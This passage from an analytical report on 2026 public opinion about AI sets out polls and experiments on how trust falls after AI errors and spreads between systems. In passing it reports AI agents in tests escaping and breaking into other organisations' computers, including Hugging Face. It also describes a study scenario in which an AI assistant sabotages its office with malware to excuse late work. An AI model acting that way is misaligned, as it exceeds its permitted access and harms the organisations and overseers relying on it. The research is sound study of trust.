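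An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, taken from October 9 to 13, found that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The 57% is 18 points higher than the 39% in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, but opinion almost certainly didn't shift that much in a month. Nearly everyone in the October poll answered either good or bad, whereas half of those in the September poll chose neither. Ipsos had found in the spring that most Americans considered AI's effects mixed, and many of them must have chosen "bad" when they had to pick one.

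The table lists the main questions that pollsters have repeated, with the two most recent readings for each.

| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading | Was the later reading after July 16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI information most or almost all of the time (Quinnipiac) | about 21%, April 2025 | 21%, March 2026 | No |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | No |
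| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31%, May 2025 | 27%, May 2026 | No |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31%, May 2025 | 39%, May 2026 | No |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 50%, 2025 | 52%, June 2026 | No |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US (Annenberg) | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 | Only its last four days |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | Yes, and so was the earlier one |

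The large changes, of eight and 11 points, all came before the break-ins. The table has no readings from after July for the questions that mention trust, so any change since then in trust in businesses' use of AI will remain unknown until Gallup's next survey.

On September 15, after the disclosures, Ipsos reported that trust in AI was mostly unchanged across a wide range of tasks, from reading medical test results to air traffic control and planning holidays. The summary gives no figures and no date for the earlier survey, so trust may have fallen slightly. But the result is what one would expect if people thought the break-ins had little bearing on whether AI can read a blood test. An agent that gets into a well-defended computer system has, if anything, shown skill. The damage should appear in integrity trust, which these task questions don't measure well.

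On November 13, YouGov asked a question that comes closer to measuring that kind of trust, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026). The answers would be a useful baseline if YouGov repeated the question after the next exposed failure.

### Jobs, data centres, politics and warnings

Worry about jobs best explains the decline before July. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points in a year, to 70%, an even larger increase than the one in expected harm. Among the young adults who turned most sharply against AI in Gallup's survey, the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%.

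The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early June in which 53% of Americans feared that someone in their household could lose a job to AI. The poll followed a wave of AI-related job cuts, including 17% of the workforce at the software firm Intuit.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, while age and party made little difference. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Someone who dislikes AI for another reason, such as fake videos or its use in schools, may answer every question pessimistically, including the one about jobs.

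Data centres are a less convincing cause, although they became very unpopular in 2026. In the Annenberg panel, opposition to building one nearby rose from 49% to 61% in four months, but largely the same people became no more negative about AI's effect on the country over that period. They seem to have treated data centres, and the water and electricity they use, as a separate issue from AI itself. Answers to polls on whether AI is "bad for society" may still mix the two, since a respondent could be thinking of either.

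Party politics may have influenced the autumn polls. President Trump opposed slowing AI development, and 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a gap of 22 points. Around the start of June, YouGov had found a five-point gap on a similar question, 71% to 66%. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, but that would explain the wider gap only if the wording affected one party much more than the other. Some Republicans may have adopted the president's position, which would have lowered the national figure and could have hidden a rise among everyone else.

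Warnings from inside the AI industry are the hardest cause to separate from the break-ins. In September a researcher at Anthropic resigned, saying that AI might wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade. Leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, and 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20 said they had followed news of those calls. By comparison, only half of Americans had heard anything about AI chatbots when Sydney was in the news.

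Some of the three-point rise between August and September could come from these warnings, because the first break-ins had been public for weeks before the August poll. But the break-ins probably made the warnings more believable, and the warnings reminded people of the break-ins. September polls could not separate their effects by asking how respondents felt about AI in general.

The October poll asked about several risks from the growth of AI, one of which closely matches the break-ins. It found that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. But there is no earlier result to compare with the hacking figure, and "AI hacking" could also mean criminals using AI as a tool. In the CBS News survey, more people worried about such misuse than about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though most worried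 about both.

Many people also feared losing control of AI well before any agent was known to have escaped from a test. In Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken 11 months before Hugging Face's disclosure, 67% of Americans said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. The break-ins may have confirmed what many of them already expected, which would give them less reason to lower their trust.

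### Differences between countries

American opinion is a poor guide to the rest of the world. The Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly survey of 32 countries, reports that enthusiasm for AI is growing in some of them and waning in others. People in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans are more likely to feel nervous. Of those surveyed, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. Canadians, Australians and the British were also among the more nervous.

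Experience at work may be part of the reason. Across the 32 countries, 62% of workers said AI had saved them time, compared with 49% in the United States. The Ipsos monitor (2026) also found that 54% of people across those countries thought AI products had profoundly changed their daily lives.

These differences suggest that attitudes depend heavily on local conditions, because people in all 32 countries could read about the same failures of Gemini and ChatGPT. They do not show how people reacted to the break-ins, however, because Ipsos had published results from the 2026 monitor by about the end of May. Comparisons across years also need care. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the Ipsos surveys, notes that the set of participating countries has changed since 2022, so a worldwide average can rise simply because a country more enthusiastic about AI has joined.

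### Using AI without trusting it

Americans' use of AI grew through most of the period in which their opinion of it declined. In Quinnipiac's polls, use for analysing data rose from 17% to 27% in the year to March 2026, alongside the growth in use for research. According to Ipsos, 24% of Americans used AI tools "often" in the spring, up from 17% the previous autumn, and the share who never used them fell from 26% to 17%. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have tried at least one major AI tool, compared with 50% in November 2024. (That last measure can hardly fall, because a person who quits has still tried it.)

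Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom the Associated Press interviewed for its report on the AP-NORC poll, regularly uses AI to create assignments and help with tests, but she is deeply concerned about what it does to children. Her views are consistent because she can check a worksheet before she hands it out, but not what millions of children are doing with chatbots.

The same split between personal and social effects appears in the October poll, where 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally and 42% said it was good for society. In the Annenberg panel, the heaviest users thought better of what AI does for them than non-users did, but were no less worried about their data. Among the heaviest users, 44% expected AI to have a positive effect on education, compared with 14% of people who had not used it in the past month. But 69% of the heaviest users expected AI to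 harm privacy and data security, almost the same share as among non-users.

Low stated trust may also be less damning than it sounds. In March 2026, 49% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they could trust AI-generated information "only some of the time". That is an appropriate level of trust in a chatbot that is reliable on only some subjects, and a person who gives that answer can sensibly keep using the chatbot and check the important parts.

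Distrust does limit some uses. People told Ipsos that they don't use AI more mainly because they don't trust the results or don't need it. Only 21% of adults in the AP-NORC poll used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Pointer interprets this as mistrust spreading into politics, but many people may not want to research candidates at all.

Quite a few people still rely on AI when the stakes are high and the help is convenient. By late September, one in three Americans, and four in ten of those under 55, had consulted a chatbot instead of a doctor about a medical question, according to Ipsos. In Quinnipiac's poll, 15% had asked AI for personal advice. These uses are better signs of reliance than research or image-making, because the person who follows the advice suffers the consequences if it is wrong.

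The Annenberg panel is an exception to the growth in use. The share of its members who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between winter and summer, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. School holidays could explain part of this, but daily use fell in every age group, including people over 65. The survey closed the day before OpenAI found that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face, so the drop can't be a response to that news. The drop shows that use can fall while general opinion of AI stays level, just as it can rise while opinion gets worse.

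ChatGPT reportedly had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public. That was 50% more than the 800 million it had in early October 2025, even though OpenAI's agents had caused the best-known of the incidents. As in 2025, two counts taken so far apart could miss a brief fall in July or August. The counts are also worldwide, so American users could have left while the total grew. But there was evidently no mass departure large enough to threaten OpenAI's business.

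Most of ChatGPT's users had little reason to leave. The agents that broke into other organisations were running in tests, and someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may not connect the break-ins with the chatbot. Even someone who follows the news closely could reasonably conclude that the break-ins reveal little about the quality of the recipe, though they reveal a lot about what happens when agents act by themselves.

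The break-ins are more likely to affect people's willingness to let agents act for them, which was already low. Ipsos found that 27% of Generation Z but only 4% of Generation X and baby boomers would trust an AI agent to choose and buy a product for them, sight unseen. In March, 80% of Americans told Quinnipiac they would not take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor. Someone who had been about to give an agent access to their email or bank account but decided against it after July would still count among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users.

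## Experiments on how trust changes after one system errs

Polls taken after the 2026 break-ins couldn't separate the effect of one failure from the effects of job cuts, party politics and other news. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees a system fail, so a difference between groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from what they saw. But the failures in these experiments are small, and some of the systems are fictional.

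Much of this research starts from two older claims. One is that trust is easier to destroy than to build. The other is that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it makes fewer mistakes than they do. If both are right, trust in an AI assistant should drop sharply after a few bad answers and recover slowly.

### The asymmetry claim

The first claim, which researchers call the asymmetry principle, comes from *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993). Slovic, a psychologist, asked college students how 45 imaginary news events at a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. They rated each event as though it were the only one, according to the record of the archived data, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998). Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. Slovic attributed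 this to psychological tendencies that others later named "negativity bias", according to *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013).

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. But people's starting attitudes also seem to matter. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys that found evidence that both the type of news, good or bad, and people's initial trust in the nuclear industry or the food supply had an effect.

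Slovic's students were predicting how they would react to hypothetical events, and people may misjudge how long a piece of news would bother them. It is also hard to find good news that matches bad news in size. A radiation leak happens on a particular day and surprises people, whereas most of them already expect a year without a leak.

### Algorithm aversion

The second claim got its name from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted the class percentile of real students. One group first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the true results. A second group made 15 predictions themselves and saw the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus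 of up to $10.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, even though its predictions would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. The result held when people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, and when the task was ranking US states by airline passengers, where people's errors were about twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

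The evidence is strong but not uniform. In the first airline study, the drop in preference for the model among people who had seen it win was not statistically significant (p = 0.111). Some similar earlier studies had also given weaker results, so the team repeated the study with 1,036 people and found a significant drop (p = 0.002).

A small loss of trust can produce a large change in behaviour. On a five-point confidence scale, the control group in the first study gave the model 3.04 and themselves 2.70. Those who had watched only the model gave it 2.49 and themselves 2.60. The drop of about half a point in confidence in the model was just enough to erase its lead. Most people who had equal confidence in both bet on the human.

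Part of this fall may have been justified. In the first study, the model's predictions missed by 23 percentiles on average, so people who had expected a sophisticated model to do better had good reason to think less of it. They were still wrong to prefer a forecaster who missed by 27. The design also can't show the effect of a single error, because people watched a series of imperfect predictions.

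*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a 2017 experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which people relied less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it err. The suggested reasons are that people expect too much accuracy at first and doubt that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites work by Renier and colleagues in which people lost trust in algorithms faster after errors, regardless of context or severity.

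The best-known counter-evidence is *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which concludes that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. This conflicts less than it appears to with the earlier experiments, acknowledged by Logg and colleagues, in which people turned to human judgment after seeing an algorithm err. In the admissions study, the control group had more confidence in the model than in themselves. People may start out favouring an algorithm and turn away from it after seeing it perform.

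*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites work suggesting that the way researchers describe the human and the algorithm changes how competent each one seems, which could explain some of the inconsistent results. It also cites a follow-up by Dietvorst's team in which people overcame their aversion when they could modify the algorithm's advice. Chatbot users can usually edit a draft or ask for another, so their aversion may be weaker than that of people who had to accept all of a model's forecasts or none.

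Some people may reject an algorithm's advice even though they trust it completely. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which low-skill workers would do best to follow an algorithm but sometimes override it to protect their reputation. This motive should matter less to people who consult a chatbot in private, because they have nobody to impress.

### How much one error should change a belief

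To judge whether people overreact to an error, we need to know how much it should lower their trust. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief given new evidence, provides an answer. In its simplest form, a person's belief about a system works like a tally of the system's past answers. The size of the tally is the belief's weight, or how much experience the belief is worth.

Suppose a user believes a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as strongly as if they had seen it give 8 right answers out of 10. If the next answer is wrong, the tally becomes 8 out of 11 and the user's estimate drops to 73%. It then takes four right answers in a row to bring the tally to 12 out of 15, which is 80% again.

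The general rule for each new answer is

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (weight + 1),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the weight grows by one each time. The table applies it to people with different starting beliefs, each with the weight of ten trials.

| Belief that the system is right | After one error | After one success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.8 points | +7.3 points |
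| 50% | −4.5 points | +4.5 points |
| 80% | −7.3 points | +1.8 points |
| 95% | −8.6 points | +0.5 points |

People with high trust should therefore react more to bad news than to good, even if they are perfectly rational. This may explain some of the asymmetry in Slovic's survey, because students who assumed a nuclear plant was well run would learn little from hearing that it was. The table also implies that people who distrust a system should react more to good news than to bad. If they don't, negativity bias explains the asymmetry better.

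How much a user should lower their trust after an error depends as much on the amount of evidence behind their starting belief as on the belief itself. A user who has seen 1,000 answers and estimates that the system is right 80% of the time should lower that estimate by less than 0.1 percentage points after one more error.

The calculation assumes that the system stays the same and that every answer is equally informative. The first assumption no longer holds once the model is updated, and the second doesn't hold if an answer is a lie, because one deliberate deception can reveal more about a company's honesty than a hundred arithmetic errors reveal about its competence.

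### Slow updating and carry-over between tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared people's reactions with this standard. They had 240 US adults work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks, with ten trials of each (7,200 in total). The assistant was right 30% of the time when spotting grammar errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

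To measure how much weight each person gave their current belief, the team asked in advance what they would think if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would think if it were wrong. Someone who expects to change their estimate a lot gives little weight to their current belief. From these answers, the team could calculate how much each person's estimate should change after every trial.

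People updated their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies. The estimates ranged from 0.47 to 0.52 of the Bayesian step, depending on how strictly the team excluded inconsistent answers. In the worked example, one error therefore lowers the belief from 80% to about 76% instead of 73%. Each later success also raises the belief by half as much as it should, so the user still needs four right answers to get back to 80%.

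A user could adjust their beliefs too little after an error and still stop using the system, so this result need not contradict algorithm aversion, even though Biswas and colleagues describe aversion as a drop in trust beyond what Bayesian updating would suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues did not calculate how far their participants' confidence should have fallen. Their main result was about a single choice between two forecasters, and a modest change in belief can reverse such a choice when people rate the two almost equally. In the newer experiment, beliefs about the AI's accuracy were also the main influence on whether people let it answer.

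Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Those whose estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Someone who finished the grammar task believing the AI was right 40% of the time would begin travel planning about 12 to 17 points lower than someone who finished at 80%.

Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality, because the tasks were unrelated and a rational user would start afresh with each one. That seems too strict. The same assistant did all three tasks, and a user who knows nothing about how it plans trips can reasonably take its poor grammar as a hint. A chatbot that fails at drawing historical pictures may also have faults in its written answers, as Gemini did. (Whether people extend their distrust to another company's system is a separate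 question.)

In the experiment, grammar was always the task the AI did worst on, so it is hard to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the AI's accuracy. The grammar question also had only two possible answers, so an AI that was right 30% of the time did worse than chance, and few people would keep using an assistant that bad.

### Mistakes that few people would make

Unlike the tally, people don't treat all errors alike. The main idea of *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) is that people judge an AI by what its results would reveal about a person. A person who fails an easy sum is probably bad at maths, but an AI can fail the same sum and still do well on problems that most people can't solve.

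Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 school mathematics problems to test how people's expectations of ChatGPT change after it fails or succeeds. ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot, solved 82% of the problems and the average person 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Participants nevertheless expected it to do worse on those problems. After learning that it had failed a problem, they lowered their expectations more if the problem was easy for people, and after learning that it had solved one, they raised them more if the problem was hard for people.

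A field experiment applied the same idea to Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents answers in which Dewey had misunderstood other people's questions. All the answers were equally useless, but half the participants saw misunderstandings that a person might plausibly make and the rest saw stranger ones. For example, when someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a plausible misunderstanding, while advice on the best brand of baby food is a stranger one.

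Beliefs about Dewey's performance fell 80% further after the strange errors than after the plausible ones, and trust fell 75% further. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen the strange errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use Dewey. That is about six people and 15 people, so the effect on actual use is much less certain than the effect on trust.

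The AI errors that make headlines tend to be strange. Almost any adult knows not to put glue in pizza, as Google's search summaries recommended in 2024, and that George Washington was white. A chatbot that overlooks a rare drug interaction may do far more harm, but a tired doctor could make the same mistake, and few people would share it as a joke. The public therefore hears most about the failures it is likely to infer too much from. News readers also rarely learn how many ordinary answers the system gave for each absurd one, which they would need to know to judge its reliability.

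The same habit can also make people trust AI too much. A person who hears that a chatbot has passed an MBA exam may assume it can also count the letters in a word. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants could assign easy and hard problems to people or to an AI. The best choice was to use the AI only for the hard ones. But 34% of those who saw a human-like AI, with a name and a typing effect, used it for everything, compared with 15% of those who saw a plain "black box".

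Dreyfuss and Raux leave open whether judging an AI like a person is an error. Most users know little about how an AI works, so comparing it with a person may be their best way to judge it. A strange failure can also be a real warning. Gemini's absurd pictures revealed that Google had tuned the product badly.

### Who normally does the job, and who made the mistake

Reactions to an error also depend on whether people consider it normal for an algorithm to do the job. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this in two studies with 1,199 people in total. In one scenario, a college screened applicants; in the other, a company checked loudspeakers for faults. Participants read that either humans or algorithms were the conventional choice, meaning they had done the work for ten years, 85% of the field used them and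 the system depended on them. Participants then read that a human or an algorithm had failed a test, for instance by missing 16 of 30 applicants who would not graduate.

Participants rated how serious and worrying the failure was on a scale from 1 to 6, and recommended either humans or algorithms for the future. The table gives the average ratings and the share who still recommended whichever had failed.

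| | College: humans are the norm | College: algorithms are the norm | Speakers: humans are the norm | Speakers: algorithms are the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness, human failed | 4.23 | 4.60 | 4.68 | 4.93 |
| Seriousness, algorithm failed | 5.01 | 4.91 | 5.36 | 5.16 |
| Still recommend the human | 55% | 18% | 48% | 7% |
| Still recommend the algorithm | 11% | 19% | 6% | 31% |

When algorithms were the norm, the bias against them shrank in people's ratings and disappeared from their recommendations, mostly because people judged humans more harshly. In the college scenario, the gap in seriousness ratings narrowed by 0.47 points, of which 0.37 came from harsher ratings of the human and 0.10 from milder ratings of the algorithm. People still rated an algorithm's mistake as serious, and most still wanted to replace an algorithm that had failed.

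Tariq and colleagues did not preregister the studies, and participants only read about invented organisations. The description of the norm also combined three things, any one of which could have produced the effect. Still, if the result carries over to chatbots, then as AI assistants become the usual way to look things up, people may keep condemning their mistakes but become less inclined to replace them with a person. The opinion polls and usage figures of 2026 fit this, though they also have simpler explanations, such as convenience.

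When a person and an AI work together, people can also lose trust in one but not the other. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot, performed by a technician with or without an AI's help. In some versions the technician made two errors and then corrected them, with guidance from the AI if it was present. The team combined the results with those of an earlier study of academic advising, which brought the total to 323 people. Errors by the human expert lowered all eight ratings of that expert, including competence, integrity and willingness to use the same person again. Among the 219 people who saw an AI take part, the errors had no detectable effect on trust in the AI.

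The medical study does not show that trust in AI is sturdier than trust in people, because the AI never made a mistake and helped to correct the technician's. Kim and colleagues also did not test whether the effect on the human was statistically larger than the effect on the AI. The study does suggest that people can hold the party that visibly erred responsible without blaming everyone involved. After a real failure, people may disagree about which party erred. In the Tempe crash, for example, investigators criticised both Uber and its backup driver.

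### Apology, explanation and denial

A company whose AI has failed in public can apologise, explain what went wrong or deny wrongdoing. The classic experiments on these responses concern people. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), the management scholars Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues had participants judge an accountant applying for a job who was accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. The accusation was either that the accountant had not known the tax rules or that the error was deliberate. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but a denial restored more when it was dishonesty.

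Their explanation is that people expect even a competent accountant to make occasional mistakes, so admitting one does little damage to trust, and the apology also signals an intention to do better. But people don't expect an honest accountant to cheat at all, so they take a single admission of cheating as proof of dishonesty. Denial lost its advantage when later evidence proved the accountant guilty. In those cases, accountants who had apologised regained more trust than those who had denied it.

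Experiments with machines give less reason to expect any response to restore trust. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, explained itself, promised to improve or denied fault. None of these responses fully restored its trustworthiness after repeated mistakes, and denial was the least effective. This fits the accountant experiment if people saw the robot's mistakes as failures of competence.

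Google apologized for testing Gemini's image generation badly but denied any political intent. This response was roughly in line with the results of the accountant experiment, but it did not persuade critics who believed that Google had a hidden agenda. Companies can rarely deny an exposed failure outright, because users have already shared the evidence. For example, OpenAI could hardly have denied in 2025 that ChatGPT was flattering people.

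An apology doesn't change a system's record of right and wrong answers. An explanation can do more, because users may learn from it which of their past experiences still count. Microsoft's claim that long conversations confused Bing's chatbot gave people who believed it a reason to keep trusting the chatbot in short ones. A real repair makes the whole record less relevant, including the successes. Users then have less evidence about the repaired system and should trust it less firmly, so another failure soon afterwards would damage their trust more.

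### How far laboratory errors resemble public scandals

Some features of these experiments probably exaggerate the effect of a failure. Participants usually have no history with the system, so a few errors make up much of what they know about it. They can also stop using it without inconvenience, whereas a person who uses ChatGPT every day would have to change their routine. The results therefore describe new users better than regular ones.

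Other features of the experiments probably make the measured effect too small. A wrong forecast costs a participant about a dollar, and nobody is hurt. Participants don't hear friends discuss the error or see politicians take sides over it. More importantly, nearly all of the systems in these studies fail at a task. None breaks into another company's computers, and no company conceals a defect. The experiments therefore mostly measure trust in competence, while the Gemini pictures and the break-ins of 2026 also raised doubts about integrity.

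The parenting experiment most closely resembles a public scandal. Participants saw a real chatbot, Dewey, fail in other people's conversations, much as the public saw screenshots of the sycophantic ChatGPT, and then decided whether to use Dewey. But they knew they were in a study, and they saw the failures without the many good answers Dewey usually gives.

Experiments are least informative about how long distrust lasts. Most end within an hour, while trust in driverless cars took about a month to recover after the Tempe crash. A regular user could get the four right answers in the worked example within a few minutes, but a person who has stopped using the assistant won't see any of them and may keep distrusting it long after the company has fixed the fault. An experiment could test this by showing news of a failure to a random half of an assistant's regular users and recording how often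 both halves use it over the next month.

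## Experiments on whether one system's failure lowers trust in others

A successor to today's AI assistants would be a different system, even if it kept the same name. How much trust or distrust it inherited would depend on how far people extend their opinion of one AI to another. If they judge each system by its own record, earlier scandals and successes would have little effect on trust in the successor. If they think all AI systems are much the same, it could lose trust because of something another company's chatbot did.

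Most experiments on this question test whether news of one algorithm's mistake makes people doubt another algorithm more than news of one official's mistake makes them doubt another official.

### Algorithms in government offices

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people, all preregistered, meaning the team recorded its plans before collecting data. In the first study, 205 people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman in Arkansas with cerebral palsy. The state had given her 56 hours of home care a week, then cut this to 32 without explanation. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, which was true, and the others read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate disability benefits in Kentucky, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

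The average rating was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person. The gap was again about half a point in a representative sample of 300 Americans and among 202 people who had trained or worked in technology. Longoni and colleagues call this effect "algorithmic transference".

Everyone in these studies read about a failure, so the results don't show what people would have expected of Kentucky's algorithm if they hadn't. If they already thought algorithms were bad at calculating benefits, the gap could have appeared even if no distrust carried over from Arkansas.

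A later study with 403 people partly answers this objection. Some participants also read that the states used different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. They rated the second algorithm's expected failure at 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those not told this, and their rating no longer differed significantly from the rating for a second person. Both groups had read about the same failure and presumably disliked algorithms equally, so the 0.64-point difference is probably distrust that carried over because the systems seemed alike.

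The team attributes this to people seeing algorithms as outsiders, who tend to seem alike. In a study of 502 people, participants rated the similarity of algorithms that do this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7, and the similarity of people who do it at 4.46. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. But participants rated similarity after predicting the second failure, so some may have been justifying their prediction.

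Human oversight also seemed to remove the effect. Expected failure fell from 5.39 to 4.30 when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. But the drop may have little to do with spillover, because people could have expected the human to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

Three of the studies asked whether people would still apply for benefits or consumer protection in their own state. People who read about a failed algorithm, and whose state would also use one, were less willing to apply than those who read the version with human decision-makers. The gap ranged from about half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. Fear of another wrong decision explained only a quarter to a third of the gap. Much of the rest may be reluctance to let software decide one's case at all, which people could feel without having heard of any failure.

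### An assistant that sabotages its office

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested how people respond when an AI does something immoral, which bears more on integrity than on competence. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto the company's equipment so that the damage would excuse its late work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of its kind in general, were to do good and bad things, such as breaking the law.

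The harmless version provides the baseline that the government studies lacked. One assistant's sabotage made people expect worse behaviour from its whole group, whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human. On a scale from 1 to 7, the expectation of bad behaviour rose from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants in general and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants in general. The rise was larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

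In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". When Ezal was an AI, its sabotage raised the expectation of bad behaviour for all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, but when Ezal was human, the expectation for all humans hardly changed (4.05 to 4.15). Participants who read about the AI's sabotage also thought AIs in general deserved less moral concern.

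A single case changed people's minds more about AIs than about humans, which Manoli and colleagues call a double standard. Even after the sabotage, though, people expected less wrongdoing from AIs than from humans. The difference in how much they changed their minds could arise without any bias. Most adults have known hundreds of people and heard about crimes all their lives, so they learn little about humanity from one more misdeed. They know much less about how AIs behave. Manoli and colleagues similarly suggest that people lack the experience to have stable moral views of AI. If so, the effect should shrink as people gain experience.

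The comparison is also uneven, because "humans" is a far broader and more varied group than "personal assistants". In the first experiment, where both groups were narrow, the asymmetry was not significant.

The sabotage raised participants' expectation of bad behaviour by 2.79 points for the AI called Ezal and by 1.10 points for AIs in general, so roughly 40% of the change carried over to AIs in general. That is a lot for one act by a fictional assistant, but participants gave their ratings immediately after reading about it. Manoli and colleagues leave it to future research whether the effect lasts for weeks or months.

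The AI agent break-ins of 2026 resembled Ezal's sabotage. Ipsos found stable trust that September, but this doesn't contradict Manoli and colleagues' result, because Ipsos asked about particular tasks, not about what AIs might do unsupervised.

### Other explanations for the spread

In the four experiments of *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that people generalise an AI's errors more broadly than comparable human errors. The researchers attribute this to people's belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

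The belief that AI can't learn could explain why people give up on a system that failed. To doubt a second system, they would also have to assume that it has the same fault, so the belief that AI systems are all alike probably contributes too. A company whose competitor has failed could address the first belief by showing that its own system improves after errors, or the second by explaining how its system differs.

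Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, studied how distrust spreads across various tasks that people do with algorithms. According to a summary by Biswas and colleagues, one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. The proposed explanation is a drop in "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly the belief that people and AI can do good work together. Someone who has had a bad experience may doubt that working with any algorithm is worth the effort, even one they consider quite different. In that case, explaining the technical differences between two systems would not restore their trust.

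### How much distrust should carry over

Spillover is a mistake only if it is greater than the systems' similarity justifies. Longoni and colleagues doubted that people were right to group government algorithms together, because agencies hire different contractors or build their own. Chatbots have more in common. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites evidence that different language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. In creativity tests, their answers resembled each other much more than people's answers did. Likely reasons include similar designs, training objectives and fine-tuning.

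A simple model shows how much similarity matters. Suppose a user thinks there is a chance *p* that any given assistant has a certain fault. Let *s* be the chance that assistants A and B are alike in this respect, so that either both have the fault or neither does. If they are not alike, A's record reveals nothing about B. After the user learns about A, the chance that B has the fault is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p* if A has it, and

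(1 − *s*) × *p* if A does not.

The table shows the results when *s* is 50%.

| Chance that B has the fault, before news of A | After A turns out to have it | After A turns out not to have it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 5% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 95% | 45% |

A user who starts out trusting assistants should become 45 points more worried about assistant B after bad news about assistant A, but only five points less worried after good news. Distrust can therefore spread between systems more easily than trust, even when people reason perfectly. For a user who starts out suspicious, trust spreads more easily, because good news about A is more surprising than bad news.

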